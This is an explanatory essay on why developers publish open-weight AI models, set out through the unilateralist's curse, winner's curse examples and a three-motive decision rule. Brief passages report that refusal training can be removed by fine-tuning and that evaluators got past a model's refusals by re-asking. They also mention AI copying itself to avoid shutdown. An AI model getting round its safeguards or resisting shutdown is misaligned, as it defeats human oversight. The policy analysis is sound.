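# Why companies release open-weight AI models: low estimates of risk or different values

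## What does a company decide when it publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Companies that publish such models include Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China. Others, such as the American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about which practice is wiser. A developer cannot take back weights it has published, and its decision affects how much other developers can achieve by being careful.

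### Weights, services and source code

A language model produces text through a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, treats them as the component that matters most for governance, because they hold what the model learned in training and let others adapt it. Training is the expensive part. Mistral used 4,000 Nvidia processors for roughly two months to train its latest large model (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Running a finished model takes far less hardware. Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that a model with 816 billion parameters runs on two linked Apple desktop computers. Anyone who downloads the weights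 therefore gets the product of the training without paying for it, but not the means to train a better model.

A closed model runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner. Customers send it requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API). The developer can read the requests, block some of them, close accounts, fix faults and switch the model off.

A company can first offer a model as a service and publish its weights later. Moonshot AI opened its newest model as a service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their publication on 5 November. Until it published the weights, Moonshot could still have decided to withhold them.

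Releasing a model's weights also discloses less than open source does, though companies and journalists often use the terms interchangeably. In science and software, open source traditionally means that outsiders can inspect the whole work. For an AI model, that would include the training data and code, which Özcan and colleagues point out are needed to rebuild the model from scratch. Most "open" releases leave these out. Dent (2026) put "open source" in quotation marks in the title *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*.

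Many developers also attach a licence. Meta's allows many developers to use Muse Spark Open for free but limits commercial use. A licence is a legal promise, however, and does little to stop anyone who intends to break it. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its earlier models, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users used them anyway.

### Why a release is permanent

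Once the weights are on a public site, anyone can copy them, share them and run them on a private machine. The developer does not know who holds a copy or what they do with it. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, the developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

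Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as filters that screen requests and staff who ban abusive accounts, so a private copy runs without them. Other safeguards are built into the weights, chiefly through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A user who has the weights can often reverse this with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. Users can also weaken it by accident when they adapt a model to a harmless purpose.

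Often an attacker doesn't need to go even that far. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the cyberattack tasks that AISI set it, the evaluators asked again a few times. A high refusal rate on standard prompts is also poor evidence of what a determined user can obtain. Mistral tested several open-weight models on malicious requests from three public test sets, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused about 94% of them, just short of the 96.6% that Mistral reported for its own Large 4. Yet The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together, its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or helping with offensive operations.

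A company must therefore take any lasting precaution before it publishes the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking material in K3.1 Pro's training data before release. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and checked it against the company's own thresholds for severe risks. Mistral offered Large 4 through its API for about three weeks so that developers, security specialists and government authorities could test it first, but kept training the model during those weeks. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports higher coding and cyber defence scores for the published version, so testers in early October had a weaker model than the one the public received at the end of the month.

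This permanence is also much of what users like about open weights. A hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it for years, since no supplier can alter or retire it. Researchers can examine the model's internals, which some kinds of safety research require. The August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that users own an AI system, free of a supplier's changing rules, only if they have its weights.

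### What one release does to everyone else's restraint

Suppose developers A and B have models that are equally good at breaking into company networks. Both sell access, watch for attacks and ban the attackers. A criminal banned by A can try B, but B bans him too. Then B publishes its model's weights. The criminal downloads them, trains away the refusals and runs the model on a rented computer, where neither developer can ban him. A's monitoring and bans still keep him off its servers, but they no longer stop him from using a model that can break into company networks.

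A cannot fix this by being stricter, because a single publisher can make a capability available to everyone. The capability stays restricted only if every developer that has it withholds it. The theory of the unilateralist's curse starts from this asymmetry. Özcan and colleagues note that in current practice, one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If A now releases its own weights, it adds little to what the criminal can already do. This added harm, usually called marginal risk, is largest for the company that publishes first.

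The effect shrinks if B's model trails the frontier, the most capable models at the time. If B is six months behind, its release gives the criminal the abilities A's customers had six months ago, but A's restraint still keeps the newest ones from him. AISI calls this gap preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equivalent tools.

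Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 as a closed model in November 2025, and the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. AISI tested both on a simulated attack against a corporate network, a chain of 32 steps that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, at an estimated $46 a run compared with $85. On this test, Anthropic's control over its model had kept that level of skill from general circulation for less than seven months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers the result weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks, where the gap was four to five months. The evaluation also did not show that open-weight models would soon repeat the much larger jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April.

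An open-weight model's lag behind the frontier helps only if someone uses the extra time. The lag also measures only relative capability, so a model months behind the frontier can still be dangerous if the frontier has advanced far enough.

### Who publishes, and how far behind they are

As of late 2026, the Chinese developers Moonshot AI (the Kimi K3 series), DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V4 and its successor, V4.1 Flash) and Z.ai (GLM-5.3) publish models near the open-weight frontier. Mistral published the one-trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released Ergo, a model for software work, on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a service. Several other companies publish some models and keep others proprietary. OpenAI has published gpt-oss-120b and Google has published Gemma 4, but both offer their flagship models only through an API. Alibaba divides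 its Qwen models in the same way. Meta released the small Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open in October, but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

The lag between open and closed models has shrunk since the first years of the technology. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, collected estimates from companies and research groups for its report *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Most of those who estimated the lag at the time put it between six and 18 months, and one recalled that an open equivalent of OpenAI's early GPT-2 had taken about 28 months. CAISI, AISI and the research group Epoch AI have made more recent measurements, and Epoch AI collects its findings in *Open-weight models*.

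| Measured by | Date | What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, best open models since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
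| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The two figures for May differ by a factor of two partly because they measure different things. CAISI tested one model, and two of its nine benchmarks used material that developers could not have trained on. Epoch AI averaged the gap for whichever open model was best at the time.

Moonshot's releases have since made the gap with leading US models harder to judge. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited Kimi K3's high coding and text rankings, but the joint British and American evaluation found it well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came closer still on general measures. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on a composite index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but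 ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53.

Open-weight models fall further behind on some harder tests. In the comparison that Amazon published with Ergo, K3.1 Pro led every closed model on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, with 77.9%, but it scored only 35.7% on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, against 70.2% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. On Amazon's own unpublished tasks, which require very long stretches of work, the best open-weight score was Ergo's 20.5%, against 72.6% for Fable 5.2. Amazon chose these tests and had Ergo to promote, but the results do little to make Ergo look good. A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models lag closed ones by about half a year, with near parity on some familiar kinds of task and a wider gap on long and unfamiliar ones.

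### Three explanations

A company that publishes the weights of a near-frontier model makes a lasting decision for many people who have no say in it. Other companies with comparable models have chosen not to publish theirs. Why do some companies choose to publish?

Companies that release a model's weights may expect less harm than more cautious developers do. On this low-risk explanation, Meta or Moonshot would withhold its weights if it shared a more cautious developer's risk estimate, meaning its judgement of how much damage release would cause through misuse or loss of control. On the values explanation, companies could agree about the danger and still decide differently, because those that release weights care more about open science or are more afraid of the concentration of power, meaning control of advanced AI by a few companies or governments. On the self-interest explanation, release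 serves the company's business or its state. For example, Nvidia and Microsoft led an industry letter in favour of open weights in July 2026, and Shepard (2026) observes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider adoption of such models would raise sales of Nvidia's chips.

These explanations can combine. Roughly, a company publishes when its own gain and the value it places on openness together outweigh the harm it expects, so a modest amount of each may lead to a release that no single consideration would have justified. They can also influence one another, since a company that stands to profit from a release has a reason to conclude that the risk is small, and may sincerely believe it.

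## What does the unilateralist's curse predict about who will release?

A theory called the unilateralist's curse supports the low-risk explanation. Even if every developer wanted only what is best for everyone and judged each release as carefully as it could, their judgements would differ, and the developers with the highest opinion of a release would be the ones to publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such a group takes harmful steps more often than is best, even though none of its members is selfish or biased.

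One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases resembles the dispute over open weights. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. In 1979 the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the weapon, but they thought secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the magazine was wrong. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner, was wrong to bring a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

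### The model

Suppose N developers have equally capable models, and each can publish its weights without asking the others. The release has a true net value, V*, equal to its benefits minus its harms for everyone affected. Nobody knows V*, so each developer estimates it. Each estimate equals V* plus an error, d, which is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of the other developers' errors. A developer publishes if its estimate is above zero.

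Suppose V* is negative, so that everyone ought to hold back. A developer publishes by mistake only if its error lifts the estimate above zero, which requires d to be greater than −V*. Let F(x) stand for the probability that an error is no larger than x. The probability that any given developer makes the mistake is then

p = 1 − F(−V*).

The weights stay private only if all N developers hold back. Each does so with probability 1 − p, and because the errors are independent, the probability that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one publishes is therefore

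P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For example, suppose the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1. The net harm of the release is then about as large as a typical error in judging it. A developer publishes only if its error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time.

| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one does | Average of the highest estimate |
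|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 29% | −0.44 |
| 4 | 50% | +0.03 |
| 5 | 58% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.54 |

As N grows, the chance that at least one developer wrongly releases approaches 100%, unless developers can only be wrong by a limited amount. Wrongly holding back matters much less. If V* is +1, the public misses the benefit only when every developer makes that mistake, and with five developers the chance of that is about one in 10,000.

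The curse is strongest for releases that are harmful but not obviously so. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 84% if V* is −0.5, but only 11% if V* is −2. This chance depends on the size of the harm relative to the spread of the estimates. If V* is −1, better testing that halved everyone's errors would therefore cut the chance of release from 58% to 11%, even if no developer became more cautious.

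### Why the releaser tends to be too optimistic

In this example, a developer that publishes has an error above +1. These errors average about 1.5, so its estimate averages about +0.5 when the release's true value is −1. Its methods may be sound, and its errors cancel out over all its decisions, but not over its decisions to publish, because a high error led it to publish.

The same effect occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. In *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, Thaler and Imas (2025) recount how engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield noticed that sites the company had won at auction usually held less oil than it expected. The company won only where it had bid the most, which was at the sites its geologists were particularly optimistic about. Bidders want the prize for themselves, whereas the agents in Bostrom and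 colleagues' model want to benefit everyone, but the selection works the same way.

In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) distinguishes an auction winner who loses money from one who profits less than expected. Similarly, an AI developer can overestimate the value of a release that still does more good than harm.

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows when voting helps a group like this. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Five developers voting on the release worth −1 would approve it only about 3% of the time, but if each could act alone, at least one would release it 58% of the time. The developers have the same information in both cases, but a vote depends on the middle estimate instead of the highest.

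None of this shows that a particular releaser was wrong. If good and bad possible releases are equally common, and their true values vary as widely as developers' errors in estimating them, about 25% of releases would be harmful when only one developer could publish. With five developers the figure rises to about 40%, so most releases would still be beneficial.

Knowing what the other developers decided helps in estimating whether a release is harmful. If one of the five publishes and the other four have judged the same release and declined, the release is harmful about 89% of the time. If three publish and two decline, it is harmful 34% of the time. By late 2026 at least half a dozen companies had published models near the open-weight frontier, so the case of a single developer publishing alone describes them poorly.

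The releaser may also be too optimistic about benefits rather than risk, since an estimate of net value combines the two. If developers' errors about benefits and harms are independent and equally large, each accounts for half of the excess optimism on average. The curse therefore lends the low-risk explanation some support, but it would operate even if every developer agreed about the risk and they differed only over how much good a release would do.

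The term "unilateralist's curse" is sometimes used differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to a race to build artificial general intelligence, in which the developers that most fear a catastrophe, and least trust their rivals' precautions, have the strongest reason to build it first. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, by contrast, the least worried developers act when the disagreement is about risk.

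### When one developer can end everyone's restraint

The same arithmetic applies when a single agent can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Keeping a dangerous capability restricted also needs everyone's cooperation, because one developer acting alone can end the restriction by publishing its weights. If restraint is worth +1 to the world, and five developers judge its value with the same errors as before, the chance that at least one abandons it is again 58%.

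Giving every developer a veto over releases would leave the public with too few open models instead of too many. If publication required the consent of all five, then in 58% of cases at least one would wrongly object to a release worth +1. The curse is a reason to worry about letting any single developer decide for the rest, whether by making a bad release or by blocking a good one.

### Developers that allow for the selection

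So far, each developer has naively acted on its own estimate, as if nobody else were deciding. A more careful developer would notice that its choice matters only if no one else publishes. It should therefore estimate what the release is worth given that all the others have declined, which is evidence against releasing. Sensible auction bidders reason the same way and offer less than their estimates, a practice known as bid shading.

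Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much developers that cannot communicate should correct for the curse, again assuming that true values are spread as widely as the errors. A lone developer should publish whenever its estimate is above zero. With two developers, each should publish only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, only if it is at least 1. Four developers that follow this rule publish a release worth −1 about 9% of the time, instead of 50%. They also miss some good releases, publishing one worth +1 about 94% of the time instead of almost always.

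Each developer must also allow for the others' caution, which complicates the reasoning. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), describes hypothetical agents that each see either a green light, meaning "go ahead", or a red one. A green light is right only 75% of the time. Suppose 15 developers receive signals of this accuracy, good and bad releases are equally likely, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly holding back.

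If every developer published when it saw a green light, any one developer's choice would matter only when the other 14 had all seen red. With 14 red lights and one green, the chance that the release is good is less than one in a million, so the developer should hold back even if its own light is green. But if all 15 reason like this, nobody publishes. The fact that the others haven't published is then no evidence of what they saw, so the developer should trust its green light.

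Developers can make harmful releases less likely if each one publishes only some of the time when its light is green. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out the underlying mathematics in 1998 for juries that must reach a unanimous verdict. With 15 developers, the right probability of publishing on green is about 15%. At least one of them then publishes a harmful model 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all simply followed their lights. They also fail to publish a good model 18% of the time. Adding more developers barely changes the 43% or the 18%, so a large group of rational developers can avoid the near-certain mistake that a naive group would make.

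Rational developers that cannot talk to each other still decide badly. The 15 make the wrong decision about 30% of the time. That would fall to 25% if one of them decided for the whole group, and to about 2% if they decided by majority vote.

Real organisations may not manage even this much. In an experiment that Thaler describes, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. John Kagel and Dan Levin found that bidders in small groups made profits, while bidders in groups of six or seven lost money. Bidders became more aggressive when they had more rivals, though they should have become more careful.

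Experience helps, but perhaps only in familiar settings. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts all the time, did no better than students in a similar experiment. The experimenters suspected that the managers relied on rules of thumb from their own trade, which didn't work in the laboratory. In real auctions for oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico, 12 of 18 regular bidders would have earned more by bidding less, according to one study, although the companies made money overall. AI developers have had only a few years to form rules of thumb about publishing powerful models, so they probably correct for the curse less well than oil companies do.

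### How well the assumptions fit model releases

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the agents share one goal and differ only in their estimates, but developers can also have different goals. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) traces some disputes about publishing AI research to fundamental views on openness and caution, and companies also have revenue to consider. A developer that publishes because it values openness or expects to profit has not necessarily overestimated the value of publishing.

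A decision to withhold a model does not always reflect a low estimate of a release's value either. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. Self-interest can also distort the estimates. If the hope of profit made every developer's estimate 0.5 too high, the chance that at least one of five publishes the release worth −1 would rise from 58% to 84%. Bostrom and colleagues treat such a bias as separate from the curse, which can occur without any bias.

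The assumption that errors are independent also fits developers poorly, because they read the same research, run many of the same tests and measure their models against one another. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Any flaw in such a test affects every company that relies on it.

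The curse is weaker when developers share errors, because their chances of making a mistake are no longer independent. If half the variance in each developer's error came from a common source, the chance that at least one of five publishes the release worth −1 would fall from 58% to about 41%. If their errors were identical, the chance would be 16%, the same as for a single developer, and a vote would be no safer than leaving the decision to each developer, because all five would vote the same way.

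Developers also watch each other, and may take rivals' restraint as a warning or a rival's release as a sign that publishing is safe. The investor Tunguz (2026) lists three announcements from one week of July 2026: Thinking Machines released its open model Inkling on the 15th, Moonshot shipped Kimi K3 on the 16th, and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 on the 19th. These could reflect three independent judgements, companies following one another, or a race for attention. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a study of organisations that combine people and AI agents, shows that the public record of two actors' choices can hide whether both made the same private error or one copied the other. Recording each actor's initial judgement before it sees the other's would distinguish the two cases.

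The same caution applies to developers that hold back. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* notes that a majority view is weaker evidence when most people who hold it got it from one source. If the more cautious AI companies formed their views in the same circles, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent refusals, and the 89% figure for a lone releaser would be too high.

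Finally, the unilateralist's curse model gives release a fixed value, whoever releases and whenever they do, but the marginal risk falls as similar models become available. Commey (2026) models this change in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* using the time each group would take to find a substitute for a withheld model. As a baseline, Commey assumes an average of about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for ordinary defenders. Under those assumptions, publishing a model, compared with withholding it, raises the attackers' expected capability a year later by 39% of what the model offers, and the defenders' by 50%. Opportunistic attackers, who are unlikely to find a substitute, gain almost the full amount. The figures are illustrative, and Commey does not conclude from them that release is better.

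According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models. Two developers who agree completely about the risks could still decide differently because one has the stronger model or would publish first. The curse applies most directly to the first release of a new capability, since that is the release other developers' restraint could have prevented.

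Developers face the decision again with each new model, so the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake grows over time. If there is an 11% chance that at least one of five developers publishes a release worth −2, and ten such occasions arise with independent errors, the chance of at least one mistake is 68%. Developers can learn from earlier releases, but perhaps slowly. In another experiment that Thaler reports, 69 students played a bidding game 20 times in which any offer lost money on average. Although they saw the result after every round, only five learned to offer next to nothing.

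*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that institutions often keep the curse in check. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule can pass it on despite some doubts, because years of testing will follow. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for new technologies, in poorly regulated areas, and where there is a small chance of extreme harm, and thought that future AI would combine all three. Rare disasters also give people even less experience to learn from. And no later check can undo the release of a model's weights, whereas a regulator can stop a drug trial or withdraw a drug from sale.

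## How can a low estimate of risk be told apart from different values?

The original model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that developers differ only in their estimates. Adding terms for profit and for concern about concentrated power shows how each motive could lead to a release.

### A decision rule with three motives

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights if

b + w·c − r + s > 0.

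Here b is the ordinary benefit of the release, such as cheaper software and easier research, r is the developer's risk estimate, and s is the developer's private gain. The release reduces the concentration of power by c, and w is the weight the developer gives to that reduction. A developer with w = 0 doesn't care how widely control of AI is spread, while one with w = 1 values a unit of dispersed power as much as a unit of ordinary benefit.

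Four developers have equally capable models, and all of them put b at 2 and c at 2.

| Developer | Risk estimate (r) | Weight on dispersed power (w) | Private gain (s) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Withholds |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Publishes |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Publishes |
| D | 3 | 0 | 2 | +1 | Publishes |

Company B releases its model weights because it thinks the risk is low, C because it wants power dispersed, and D because it profits. Thomas Austin resembles B because he expected the rabbits he released in Australia to do little harm. The staff of *The Progressive* resemble C because they accepted that printing the secret of the hydrogen bomb might help other countries build one, and chose to print it anyway.

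Anyone who sees only the decisions cannot tell B, C and D apart. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates the same problem in economics with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters took as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski worked out what six hypothetical proposers would offer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of them offer exactly half, including two who care only about their own money but think a smaller offer is too likely to be refused.

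Observers who don't know what someone else expects tend to make an assumption about it, which can mislead them. Manski notes that if students ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. Someone who puts the risk of a release at 3, and assumes that B does too, will likewise conclude that B doesn't care about the harm.

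### Changing one thing at a time

The three releasers differ in what would stop them from releasing. The four developers might pool their risk estimates and all adopt the average, 2.5. A law or treaty might disperse power just as well without the release, so that c falls to zero. Or D's private gain might disappear.

| Developer | Original score | Risk estimates pooled | Power dispersed by other means | No private gain |
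|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| C | +1 | +1.5 | −1 | +1 |
| D | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | −1 |

Each change stops one of the three releasers, and the other two still publish. Pooling the estimates makes C and D more willing to release, because B's low estimate lowers the average. Pooling also doesn't show whose estimate was right. If the true risk is 1, B was right, and averaging its estimate with the other three stopped a good release.

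A company with several motives is harder to classify. One with r = 1, w = 1 and s = 2 scores +5, and no single change in the table would stop it from publishing. Another, with r = 2.5, w = 0.2 and s = 0.3, scores only +0.2 and would stop if its risk estimate rose to 3, if c fell to zero or if its private gain vanished. Each change therefore shows whether a company would have published without a particular motive, which doesn't fully explain why it published.

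### Three tests of real conduct

Nobody can set these quantities for a real company, but events sometimes change them. The first test is how a company responds to evidence of danger that more cautious developers also have. Strong enough evidence would stop any of the three releasers, so the test depends on how much evidence is needed. B stops once its risk estimate reaches 2, whereas C and D continue until theirs reach 4. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, calls for thorough testing before release and rejects any precommitment to publish regardless of the risks. A company that made such a commitment would have ruled out responding to the evidence.

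A company that keeps publishing model weights may still believe that the risk is low, because people who see the same evidence don't always reach similar estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 trial with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated and looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

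Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same prior beliefs, and know each other's conclusions, cannot disagree. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice, partly because people start from different priors. The two groups in the trial also had different priors. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. People with different priors can continue to disagree however much data they exchange, even if they share the same values.

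The sceptics rarely found theoretical arguments persuasive, but they expected to change their minds if an evaluation group found that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid shutdown. This test therefore works better after a capability has been demonstrated than after a new argument has been made.

Philosophers call people epistemic peers when they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. On one common view, a peer's disagreement is a reason to doubt your own answer. On this view, B has a reason to raise its risk estimate when it learns that the others put the risk at 3. C already agrees with A about the risk, and learning that A doesn't mind concentrated power gives C no obvious reason to mind it less.

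The second test is how a company responds to other ways of dispersing power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could seize control of a state. They accept that making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but they would share dangerous capabilities, such as military research, only with trusted outsiders, including auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of more than one branch of government. A developer like C should welcome such arrangements if they work. If it dismisses them without explaining why they would fail, concern about concentrated power is probably not its reason for publishing.

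Some people would reject these alternatives on principle. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that a company that controls access to frontier AI can come to see itself as the technology's governor and assume that it is entitled to decide who gets access. Sharing with a few institutions doesn't answer that objection if the company chooses them. A fairer test would offer an alternative in which a public body decides who gets access. The objection also applies to releasing weights, since the company makes that decision for everyone. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) treats control over what is opened, when and on what terms as a form of power in itself.

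The third test is whether a company keeps publishing its models when its commercial position changes. If it stops as soon as it can earn more from a closed model, and the danger hasn't changed, its earlier releases probably served its business. But the danger often changes too. A company that catches up with the frontier can charge more for its model, but publishing that model would also add more risk than publishing one that trailed its rivals. A company's response to a rival's release is also hard to interpret, because the release both leaves less power to disperse and lowers the marginal risk of publishing.

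Comparing the models a company publishes with those it withholds can help. A company worried about misuse would withhold the models most useful to attackers, while one worried about revenue would withhold those that customers pay most for. A flagship model often fits both descriptions, so the company's decision is more revealing for a model that sells well but would be of little use to an attacker, or the reverse.

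### Fear of concentrated power is partly a forecast

The weight w is a value, but c is a prediction about how concentrated control would be without the release and how much the release would change that. Konwinski's argument combines the value that democracy should distrust concentrated power with the forecast that the incentives of a few organisations are pushing AI towards concentration. Davidson and colleagues' warning also depends on a forecast, since the coups they describe would require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025.

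Even if power is becoming more concentrated, publishing weights may do little to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) predicts that open weights will increase competition among companies that build applications, but describes their effect on competition among model developers as less certain. Researchers can check part of this with download records, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses to measure how concentrated the use of open models is, by developer and by country. But downloads don't show who controls the most capable systems.

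Joseph Rotblat's case shows how such a forecast can go wrong. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

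The curse can affect forecasts like this one. Suppose five developers all set w at 1, b at 2 and r at 3, but the release would do nothing to disperse power, so c is really 0 and the release's true value is −1. If the developers judge c with a typical error of 1, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 58%, the same as when they misjudge the value of a release in the original model. Any developer that publishes does so because it overestimated how much the release would disperse power, not because it underestimated the risk. Pooling estimates of c could prevent this.

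Some people think distributing AI widely also makes it safer. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analyses a podcast interview with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun argued that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no single actor gains a lasting decisive advantage. He and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy disagreed partly about whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. A developer that shares LeCun's view may sound as if it values openness for its own sake when it actually has a low estimate of risk.

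A risk estimate can contain a value judgement. Two developers may both see a 1% chance of the same disaster, but if one rates the disaster as 300 units of harm and the other as 100, their risk estimates will be 3 and 1. Asking each for the probability alone would show that they agree on the facts. Developers may also measure risk from different baselines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each seems acceptable. A developer that counts only the latest increase will report a lower figure than one that counts the whole series.

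### Which errors and values lead to a release

The curse can also select a developer that overrates the benefits of a release. A fifth developer, E, might agree with A that r is 3 but put the ordinary benefit at 4 instead of 2. Its score would be +1, so it would publish, and pooling the risk estimates would not stop it.

However, developers that release a model and make only E's mistake should be uncommon. Suppose that a release is worth −1, and that errors about its benefits and its risks are independent, equally large, and have a combined standard deviation of 1. About 92% of the developers that wrongly release the model will have underestimated the risk at least slightly, and about the same share will have overestimated the benefits. Most will have done both, because two moderate errors that both favor release are more likely than a single large one.

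People act alone too often even when they share a goal. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Those who could impose a decision on everyone had the same goal but different information. They tended to go ahead when their own information slightly favoured it, although others might have known better. Their dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome held them back somewhat, especially when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Few companies can publish a frontier model, so some may withhold one for fear of blame even though they think releasing it would do more good than harm.

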